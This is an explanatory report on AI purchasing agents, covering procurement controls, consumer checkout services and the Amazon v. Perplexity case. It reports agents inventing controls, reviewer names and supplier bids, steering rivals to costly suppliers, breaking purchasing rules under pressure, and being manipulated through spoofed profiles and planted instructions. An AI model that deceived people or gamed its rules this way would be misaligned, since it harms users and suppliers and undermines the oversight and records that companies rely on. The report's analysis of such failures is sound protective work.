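| The offer as the agent received it, including hidden text | A false rebate or an injected instruction |
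| The approval screen and the user's response | What the user actually accepted |
| Open and closed mandates | Which limits applied and who signed them |
| Merchant's and processor's receipts | What the shop sold and how much it charged |
| Logins, devices and delivery address | Whether someone else used the account |

Ordinary code should write these records as events happen. If a language model writes them afterwards, it may describe a sensible purchase that never took place. A note such as "user wanted a premium chair" is useless without the words the user typed. The records should also include any question the agent asked, because a user who answered "yes, $300 each" can't blame the agent for the second chair.

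Providers have to keep records for as long as a claim is possible. Card disputes often have to start within about 120 days, and a European user can have 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. In England, a claim for breach of contract can usually start up to six years after the breach. Keeping every web page for that long would be excessive and would mean storing a lot of personal data. A provider could keep the full pages for 13 months and the request, approval, mandates and receipts for six years, and keep relevant records longer if a dispute is already under way.

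The user also needs a copy outside the agent provider's control, because they may be claiming against the provider, and it could close their account or go out of business. After each order, the provider should email the user the request, the approved offer, the limit and the receipt, and let them download the rest at any time.

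## Agents that buy for companies

When an AI agent orders the wrong chairs, a company has fewer ways to undo the purchase than a consumer does. The 14-day right of withdrawal in the EU and the UK covers only people who buy mainly for private purposes, so a bakery that buys a mixer online doesn't have it, and neither does a self-employed designer who buys a monitor for work. In the US, Regulation E caps losses from unauthorised payments on consumers' accounts but not on companies' accounts. A company therefore relies on commercial sales law and whatever it agreed with the supplier.

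### When a business can send goods back

Commercial sales law lets a company reject goods that don't match the contract, but the conditions differ:

| Law | When the company can reject the goods | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Commercial Code | They differ from the contract in any respect, though the seller can often still correct the problem | Notify the seller within a reasonable time after delivery |
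| UK Sale of Goods Act 1979 | They are defective or not as described, unless the breach is too slight to justify rejection | Reject them within a reasonable time |
| German Commercial Code and Civil Code | Usually only after the seller has failed to repair or replace them | Inspect them and report defects without delay |
| UN sales convention, for many cross-border sales | The breach is fundamental, meaning it largely deprives the buyer of what the contract promised | Inspect them promptly and report defects within a reasonable time, two years at most |

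These deadlines are easy to miss when an agent handles the paperwork, because the agent receives the carrier's delivery notice but a person has to open the boxes. The agent should ask a named person to inspect the goods on the day they arrive, and send the supplier a dated description of any defect as soon as that person reports it. A German company that leaves a pallet of cracked tiles wrapped for three weeks will probably have to pay for them.

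None of this helps if the supplier delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The company can then return the goods only if the supplier's terms allow it, so the agent has to settle those terms before it orders. Suppose a company needs ten laptops. One supplier charges $9,000 and takes nothing back. Another charges $9,150 and accepts unopened laptops within 30 days for a 10% restocking fee. If the laptops turn out to be the wrong model, the company could resell the first batch for perhaps $5,400 and lose $3,600, or return the second and lose $915. The dearer offer is better value if the chance of a mistake exceeds

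$150 / ($3,600 − $915) = 5.6%.

If the IT department has specified the exact model number, the company can probably take the cheaper offer.

The agent should get the terms in writing, including the deadline for cancelling and who pays for return freight. If the purchase order allows returns for 30 days but the supplier's confirmation makes all sales final, the companies may later dispute which terms apply. The agent should compare the two documents as soon as the confirmation arrives, while cancelling still costs little.

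### From purchase request to payment

Companies divide a purchase into steps so that one careless or dishonest employee can't spend money alone. Accountants call this separation of duties. For the laptops, it could look like this:

| Step | What the agent may do | What someone else should do |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase request | Turn "laptops for the new starters" into a model and a quantity | An employee makes the request and names the budget |
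| Approved suppliers | Choose from the list and suggest additions | The finance team adds suppliers and changes their bank details |
| Quotation | Collect quotes and compare prices, delivery and return terms | An employee checks some of them against the originals |
| Approval by amount | Prepare a summary | Ordinary code approves small orders and a manager approves large ones |
| Purchase order | Send the approved order | Ordinary code blocks any order that differs from the approval |
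| Delivery | Ask for an inspection | An employee counts the laptops and records the result |
| Invoice and payment | Compare the documents and flag differences | The finance team or its software releases the payment |

An agent can therefore do most purchasing tasks, but the agent that places an order mustn't also approve it, add the supplier or record the delivery. If it could do all of these, one planted instruction might make it invent a supplier and pay for goods that don't exist.

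The steps also have to happen in the right order. In a worked scenario in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), the agent pauses for human approval above a threshold and sends the purchase order only after every check succeeds. *Flowr* (2026) describes a system for supermarket chains that sends each draft order to a human approver and to the agent that contacts suppliers at the same time. This is safe only if the agent waits for approval before contacting suppliers.

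An approval must also name the approver and cover one exact order. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes tying each approval to a hash of the transaction, much as AP2 ties a payment to a basket. If a payment needs two approvers, both must approve the same hash, so nobody can change the amount after the first approves.

### One $9,000 need, two $4,500 orders

Suppose orders above $5,000 need a manager's approval. The agent orders five laptops for $4,500 on Monday and five more on Wednesday. It may have an innocent reason, such as a supplier with only five in stock, or it may have worked out that small orders go through faster. Ordinary code can't tell which, but it can add up the orders:

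| Check | Monday's order | Wednesday's order |
|---|---|---|
| Approved supplier | Passes | Passes |
| This order is at most $5,000 | $4,500: passes | $4,500: passes |
| This department's laptop orders over 45 days total at most $5,000 | $4,500: passes | $9,000: needs approval |

Like the $300 grocery budget, this rule needs a running total. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, point out that checking each order separately would miss the violation, even if every check were perfect. A monthly budget can miss it too. Both laptop orders would pass under the limits in *Provable Compliance*'s example, which are $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month.

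The total has to cover every supplier, or the agent could avoid the check by splitting a purchase between two of them. It also has to include orders still in progress. Otherwise, two orders sent in the same second could each be checked against a total of zero.

By the time the cumulative check stops Wednesday's order, the company has already committed $4,500. A better rule is to require approval for the original request for ten laptops, however many orders it takes to fulfil it. The cumulative check then serves as a backup in case someone splits the request too.

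Regular purchases will cause false alarms. An office that spends $800 a week on coffee and fruit reaches $5,600 with its seventh order. The manager can approve a fixed quarterly budget in advance so these orders don't interrupt anyone.

The 45-day window comes from a study of human buyers. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examined purchases by public bodies in Colombia that fell just below the threshold for a full tender, and checked for other purchases by the same body in the same product family within 45 days. Some purchases were split, but splitting explained little of the suspicious cluster below the threshold. Later additions to contracts were a clearer sign than splitting. Contracts that buyers had apparently kept below the threshold were 9.8 percentage points more likely to grow afterwards than other contracts of the same value.

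The check should therefore run again whenever an order changes. If a $4,900 order doesn't need a manager's approval and the supplier then adds $300 for freight, the company spends $5,200 that no one approved. The limit can also change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reads its $20,000 limit at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. The company lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through, but the agent doesn't check it again and closes the deal for more than $10,000.

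### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

Before paying, the company compares the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice, a check called three-way matching. For example, a company orders ten laptops at $900 each, and an employee accepts nine and rejects one with a broken screen. If the invoice is for $9,000, the documents don't match. The company owes only $8,100 for the nine laptops until a replacement arrives, so the agent should hold the invoice and ask for a corrected one.

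*AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests agents with six invoices. During the task, a corrected delivery record creates a new mismatch. The first attempt to post an invoice returns only "submitted", so the agent has to look up the true status. In a related purchasing task, the first order returns "pending", and an agent that mistakes this for a failure may order twice.

Missing delivery records are another weak point. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent that handles invoices held up for this reason, partly by prompting the creation of the record. If people create the record just to clear the invoice, without counting the goods, matching the two doesn't show that the goods arrived.

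A match also doesn't show that the right people approved the purchase. *TRACE* (2026) describes a case in which an agent let a $45,000 invoice skip the procurement department's review because its written procedure required one only from $50,000. The company had lowered the threshold to $25,000 without updating the document. The supplier's database entry contained a flag requiring the review, but the procedure didn't tell the agent to check it. Companies should keep thresholds in one place and have the software read the current value from there.

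### Purchasing rules in the agent's instructions

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested whether companies can rely on purchasing rules written into an agent's instructions. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. The instructions included an environmental rule that purchases over $1,000 had to come from certified suppliers. For an order of toner, the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

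Ten of the twelve models always followed the rule when it was a plain command and there was no competing pressure. Mentioning a small fine and an unlikely audit made several models comply less often, apparently because they weighed the fine against the savings. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. Pressure from managers and employees also caused many violations. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models.

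Ten of the models were open-weight, so the results may not carry over to the strongest agents of late 2026. But as with spending limits, enforcing the certification rule in ordinary code is safer than relying on the agent. The code can remove uncertified suppliers from the list before the agent sees it and refuse orders to any supplier not on the list.

### What happened in Project Vend

The best-known test of an agent buying for a business is Anthropic's *Project Vend*. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and talking to customers. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents by letting them run businesses, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

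The agent was good at finding suppliers, including two for a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted. It was much worse at handling money. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It made its largest loss by buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than they cost.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But the agent had no way to pay, so a human checked every purchase, and the results don't show how it would have done alone.

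Anthropic also gave the agent a second agent as its boss, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The boss refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents supported an employee's proposal for a contract to lock in a price for onions in January, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

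Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A company shouldn't count two such agents as separation of duties, even if they have different names and job titles. A second agent running on a different model might catch more mistakes, but a fixed rule or a person is safer for approving payments.

### Invented reviewers and 6,000 napkins

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none of the agents running them had made a meaningful profit. One agent offered a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000.

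Some agents also made up controls that did not exist. One running on GPT-5 described a tool that filled an Amazon basket and left the final click to a human. Another, on a small open model, said at least two members of a pricing and finance team reviewed every price. When asked for their names, it made those up too. This is another reason to have ordinary code keep the records.

One bad order failed because a person still had to make the final purchase. Some people had copied an Andon Labs employee's profile on the chat service Slack and persuaded the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only display names, so it couldn't tell the fake profile from the real one.

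Andon Labs has since let agents run larger businesses. NBC News reports that an agent in San Francisco ordered a shop's stock and haggled with suppliers, while people approved significant purchases and set a cap of about $100,000. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, has managed a café since April 2026. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. Mona also missed bakeries' order deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on Mona's purchase of 120 eggs, although the café has no stove.

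An approval threshold of $5,000 wouldn't have stopped any of this. Andon Labs blames the agent's limited memory, which made it forget earlier orders. A stock database and a simple check of new orders against recent use would help. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. At ten sales a day and two napkins per sale, 6,000 napkins would last 300 days. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

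### Better models in a simulated business

Newer models do much better in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes Andon Labs' test, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and faces problems such as hostile suppliers. Each model gets five runs. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 turned $500 into an average of $11,182, the highest result at the time. In a separate contest between several models in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000.

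TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Both practices would get a real company into trouble. A supplier that lowers its price because of an invented bid may be able to cancel the contract for misrepresentation. Futurism describes a contest in which Claude deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, so an agent should compare prices before trusting a rival's recommendation.

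The test scores only the final bank balance, so it rewards this behaviour if nobody punishes it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Its successor in the tests, Claude Fable 5, moved back towards the earlier behaviour, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A company that judges its purchasing agent only by the savings the agent reports creates the same incentive, so it should also check a sample of the agent's messages to suppliers.

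### Savings from reading contracts

There is less public evidence from ordinary companies. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes one of the clearest successes, in which a manufacturer used a language model to search thousands of its supply contracts, not to place orders. The model found price reductions that suppliers had agreed to but the procurement department had never claimed, because the contracts were so complex. The company saved millions of dollars.

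Reviewing contracts is a good first task for an agent that a company doesn't yet trust to buy. The model needs access to the contracts but not to a payment method, and an employee can check each finding against the clause it came from. If the model misreads a contract, the company loses some of that employee's time, whereas a mistaken order for laptops that the supplier won't take back could cost it $3,600.

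## What shopping agents on the market do

Consumers can already buy products through agents offered by most of the large AI companies. In nearly all of these services, as of late 2026, the agent finds the product, the user approves the order, and the shop handles everything afterwards. The companies promise very little to a user whose agent picked the wrong product.

### Who approves, who sells and who refunds

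OpenAI offers two ways to buy. Most ChatGPT users get product suggestions and then pay on the merchant's site, as OpenAI confirms for shops that run on Shopify. The other way is ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026 for OpenAI's "dots" agents. At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US can use it (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a stand-in card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

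Google's agentic checkout, which is also available only in the US, buys on the shop's site with Google Pay. Google developed it from price tracking in November 2025. The user sets a target price, and Google offers to buy the product once the price drops to that level. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Google's promise to ask for permission and buy only after the user confirms.

Amazon's "Buy for Me" lets people use the Amazon app to order from other shops. Amazon's agent fills in the checkout on the other shop's site. According to ZonWizard, a company that sells software to Amazon sellers, Amazon's role then ends, and the outside shop handles delivery, returns and customer service.

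Perplexity has an in-chat checkout and a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop in the user's own accounts. According to PayPal, the user of the in-chat checkout picks a product from a participating merchant and confirms the payment. Perplexity said in October 2025 that Comet would also ask the user before sensitive actions such as purchases.

Microsoft launched Copilot Checkout in the US in January 2026, with PayPal, Shopify and Stripe as partners. The user pays inside the chat, but the shop remains the seller. That month, the Chinese company Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to its marketplace Taobao, its travel site and the payment service Alipay. Users can order a meal and confirm the payment in the chat.

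Link, a wallet from Stripe, handles only the payment. Users connect it to an agent from another company and approve each spending request.

| Service | Who approves | Limits | Seller and returns | If the agent chooses badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT shopping results | User, at the shop's checkout | A budget in the request | The shop | User should check before buying |
| ChatGPT Wallet | User, every order | Planned | The shop | The card's usual dispute rights |
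| Google agentic checkout | User, every order | Target price, and no more than the confirmed total | The shop | Contact the shop |
| Amazon "Buy for Me" | User, every order | The approved total | The outside shop | Contact the shop |
| Perplexity with PayPal | User, every order | The approved total | The shop | PayPal covers some missing or misdescribed goods |
| Copilot Checkout | User, every order | The approved total | The shop | Terms of October 2025: use Copilot "at your own risk" |
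| Alibaba's Qwen | User, at payment | The approved total | Shops on Alibaba's platforms | The platform's usual complaints process |
| Link agent wallet | User, every spending request | The approved request | The shop | User is responsible |

The open mandates and monthly budgets that payment companies have designed have barely reached consumers. OpenAI expects users to hand over purchases entirely at some point, within limits on spending, categories or time periods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). OpenAI is right to start by having users approve purchases, because agents still often misread requests.

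The main exception is Amazon, which in November 2025 let its assistant Rufus buy a product automatically when it reached the user's target price, and gave the user 24 hours to cancel. Amazon can offer this more safely than an outside agent provider because it controls the order, refund and return. Alibaba has the same advantage with Qwen. The drawback is that a shop's own assistant tends to be biased in the shop's favour.

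Several of these services are also limited to the US, so when Google refers a buyer to the merchant, the merchant's policy determines how much the mistake costs the buyer. Buyers in China are better off because the law gives them seven days to return most online purchases without giving a reason.

### What users approve and what they have to accept

Google tells buyers who receive the wrong item to contact "the merchant where you purchased the goods," and it gives the same advice for cancellations, returns and late deliveries. This is reasonable if the shop sent the wrong headphones, but not much help if Google's agent ordered the wrong ones, because the shop sent what was ordered.

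Google protects users well against price increases. If the user confirms a total of $150, the purchase fails if the price rises to $151 before the agent pays, but goes through if it drops to $149. However, agentic checkout doesn't support promo codes or loyalty rewards, so a user with a 10% code would pay $15 more on that $150 order through the agent than by entering the code themselves. Google should mention this on the approval screen.

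Link has the clearest terms on agents' mistakes. Users are responsible for what a connected agent buys, "including when the agent selects a different product, merchant, or option than you intended". Link refers them to the company that runs the agent. If a user approved the spending request and then doesn't want the product, Link treats this as a change of mind and refers them to the shop.

An approval can therefore count against the user. Suppose someone asks for wireless headphones and taps "approve" on a $150 request, but the agent buys a wired pair. The shop takes them back for a 15% restocking fee, and postage costs $8. The user loses

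0.15 × $150 + $8 = $30.50,

and Link's terms don't require it to pay any of that. Link can't see the order details either, so it would struggle to tell the agent's mistake from the user's regret. ChatGPT Wallet should produce better evidence, since it shows the user the items and creates a record of the purchase they authorised.

Link may refund a payment if the shop charged twice, the user believes the charge was fraudulent, the charge came after they disconnected the agent, or it went through without their biometric approval. It pays up to $500 per transaction. Users can also dispute the charge with their bank, but it's best to ask Link first because it won't review a payment that is already in dispute there. It's also best not to wait long for Link's answer, because US credit card users may have only 60 days from their statement to dispute a charge, even though Link accepts requests for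 120 days.

ChatGPT Wallet relies on the card's own protections for what OpenAI calls eligible disputes, such as a defective item. These wouldn't cover the wired headphones, which work. American Express calls the wallet the first integration of its system for agent payments, so Amex cardholders who pay through it may be among the first who can use the company's promised purchase protection for agent errors once it is in force.

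A shopping agent's suggestions can be wrong before the user reaches any checkout. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT can misunderstand what a user wants, and price changes may take time to appear. The price it shows first usually comes from the first merchant in the list, which may not be the cheapest. ChatGPT also writes labels such as "Budget-friendly", which may only mean that reviewers often mention good value. Users should be as suspicious of these labels as they would be of a seller's. OpenAI advises users to check the final price and return policy with the merchant, which is sensible but leaves them with much of the work they wanted the agent to do.

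### Instant Checkout and its replacement

OpenAI introduced its first checkout, Instant Checkout, in September 2025 and retired it in March 2026. Fortune (2026) describes it as error-prone and attributes its low take-up among merchants to the fee OpenAI charged them. Walmart, one of the biggest partners, reported in March that shoppers bought about a third as often inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to its website.

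ChatGPT Wallet avoids some of these problems. It works with shops' existing checkouts, and for now OpenAI takes no cut of purchases, which removes one conflict of interest. Merchants keep control of prices, delivery, returns and customer service, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

Existing checkouts often have software that blocks bots. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, points out that merchants will have to do most of the adjusting, because a shop that used to block every automated checkout now has to recognise the ones it wants. OpenAI asks shops to accept Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent sign its requests so the site can verify them. It is also working with fraud-prevention companies, including Forter.

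Until that works reliably, a fraud filter may cancel an order that the user approved and the card network accepted. The agent should therefore keep checking the order until it ships.

On 6 February 2026, Alibaba gave away vouchers for drinks through its Qwen app, and users placed more than 10 million orders in about nine hours. The app stalled and tea shops couldn't keep up. Because the drinks were free, the orders are weak evidence of what people would let an agent buy with their own money. But they do show that an agent can send a shop more orders in an hour than its staff can fill, and the shop then has to cancel and refund the excess.

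### A sticker with a photo of trousers

The best-documented errors in Amazon's "Buy for Me" affected shops that never asked to take part. The stationery seller Angie Chua found that Amazon had listed her products without her agreement. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (6 January 2026) reports that the listing for one of her vinyl stickers showed a pair of trousers, which she says she doesn't sell. Amazon says it doesn't generate AI images of a brand's products, so the source of the photo remains unclear.

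Chua also received orders for products that were out of stock or that she had removed from her site. She cancelled several of these orders and refunded the buyers. Even after Amazon told her it had taken the listings down, traces of her products remained in its store.

The buyers seem to have got their money back, but only because a small shop did unpaid work to correct another company's catalogue. If Chua had overlooked those orders, a buyer would have had to complain to a shop that never offered the product. Amazon lets shops opt out, and Microsoft similarly enrolled Shopify merchants in Copilot Checkout automatically after a period in which they could decline. An opt-out suits a large retailer with staff who read such notices, but the agent provider should ask small shops first, or at least check the live product page before it accepts an order.

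It's hard to say how common such errors are, because few public tests count purchases on named services. Visa's exercise, with 330 shopping trips, is the largest for general shopping agents. But Visa sells payment services for agents, and it counted a suitable suggestion as a success even without a purchase. Fowler's test was a single order of eggs. A shopper can't learn from either test whether Google or OpenAI is more likely to order the right headphones. A useful test would place the same hundred orders through each service, then return twenty of them and report how much money came back.

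### Amazon v. Perplexity

The in-chat checkouts need a merchant's cooperation, but an agent like Perplexity's Comet can try to shop anywhere the user has an account. Campbell (2026), in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, reports that the public dispute began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California, alleging that Comet's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent.

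Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 the district court barred Comet's assistant from Amazon accounts, reasoning that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission regardless of what customers had allowed.

The appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit, lifted that injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains how the decision turned on the route the data takes:

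1. The user asks the assistant to buy something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as where to click.
4. The user's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the Ninth Circuit found that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for shopping with an agent.

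The ruling is a preliminary assessment under two anti-hacking laws and does not establish a general right to send agents into shops. The case continues. The result might differ for an agent that acts with more autonomy, or for one that runs on its provider's servers, as OpenAI's Operator did, because the provider's computers would then contact the shop directly. The court also left open contract and tort claims, and stated in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

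Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon as calling the tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse with a popup stating that an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions its customers have agreed to. The next day, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly, the August ruling will also lose its main factual basis.

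### May a shop shut agents out?

For now, US shops can mostly block purchasing agents. The August decision limits what Amazon can get from a court under anti-hacking law, but doesn't require it to let any agent through its bot filters. United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan block agents too.

Amazon first argues that Muse is a security risk because it doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's security concerns about Comet unconvincing, but prompt injection is a real risk when a logged-in agent can reach saved cards and addresses. A shop can reduce that risk without banning agents, for example by asking the account holder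 for a code before shipping to a new address.

Amazon also argues that agents spoil the customer's experience. They bypass its personalised pages, and Amazon told the court that Comet might not find the best price or product. The judges considered this evidence weak and abstract. It's also an odd harm for Amazon to claim, because the customer is harmed most by a bad choice and can stop using the agent. Amazon's own loss is more obvious in advertising, since sponsored products are worth less if agents ignore them.

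Perplexity answers that an agent works for the user and should have the same access. A shop doesn't get to decide which browser its customers use or whether a relative helps them. The Ninth Circuit sympathised, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". But unlike a relative, Comet can visit thousands of accounts at once, and a mistake in its software could affect all of them on the same afternoon.

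Amazon prefers to compare agents with food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. California prohibits delivery apps from listing restaurants without an agreement. But the comparison fits "Buy for Me" much better than Comet. A delivery app shows the restaurant's menu and takes the order in its own app, as Amazon did with Chua's stickers. Comet's users shop in Amazon's store, using accounts Amazon gave them.

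The main difficulty is identification. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is fair, because a shop can't otherwise investigate fraud or stop a faulty agent. But an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so Perplexity has little reason to identify Comet if Amazon will then block it. Agents should have to identify themselves, and in return a large shop should need a specific reason to refuse them, such as fraud or excessive traffic. A small shop without the staff to deal with agents should have more freedom to refuse them.

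China had a similar dispute in December 2025, when ByteDance released a phone whose Doubao assistant could operate other companies' apps. Some users soon had trouble logging in to WeChat, and ByteDance restricted what the assistant could do in financial apps. Even a company that controls the phone can't guarantee that its assistant will have access to the shopping apps on it.

### Returning something after the agent loses access

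A shop can block an agent after the agent has bought something but before the user has returned it. Suppose an agent buys headphones from a shop with a 30-day return policy. They arrive on 1 December, and the shop blocks the agent on 7 December. The user can still return them until 31 December, but the agent can no longer open the order, request a return label or check whether the shop has approved the refund. If the user was relying on the agent for this, they could lose the full price.

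The user can usually log in and return the headphones themselves if they know they have to, so the agent should report a block immediately, along with the order number and the deadline. It shouldn't disguise itself to get back in. Amazon's popup is addressed to the customer, whose account is at risk, and a customer who loses their account may also lose the order history they need for a claim.

If a shop's site blocks the agent, EU and UK users can still validly withdraw from a purchase by email. In the US, a shop can require users to make returns through its website.

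Link warns that an agent may have used a different email address at checkout from the one in the user's Link account, and "Buy for Me" creates a special address for contacting the outside shop. If the agent loses access or the user switches services, messages about the return may go to an inbox nobody reads, which is another reason to give the shop the user's own address.

Refunds are also harder to check when banks block agents. According to Google's *Pay on an app or website*, Google doesn't hold the money, and refunds go back to the original payment method. An agent without access to the bank account can see the shop's message that a refund is on its way, but not whether it arrived. It should give the user the amount and a date to check for it.

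Before ordering, an agent should check whether the shop will let it manage the purchase afterwards. Suppose one shop sells a pair of headphones for $150 but blocks agents after the sale, while another charges $152 and accepts returns from agents. The extra $2 is worth paying for a user who tends to forget deadlines. A user who never misses deadlines can buy the cheaper pair, as long as the agent makes clear that they will have to handle any return themselves.
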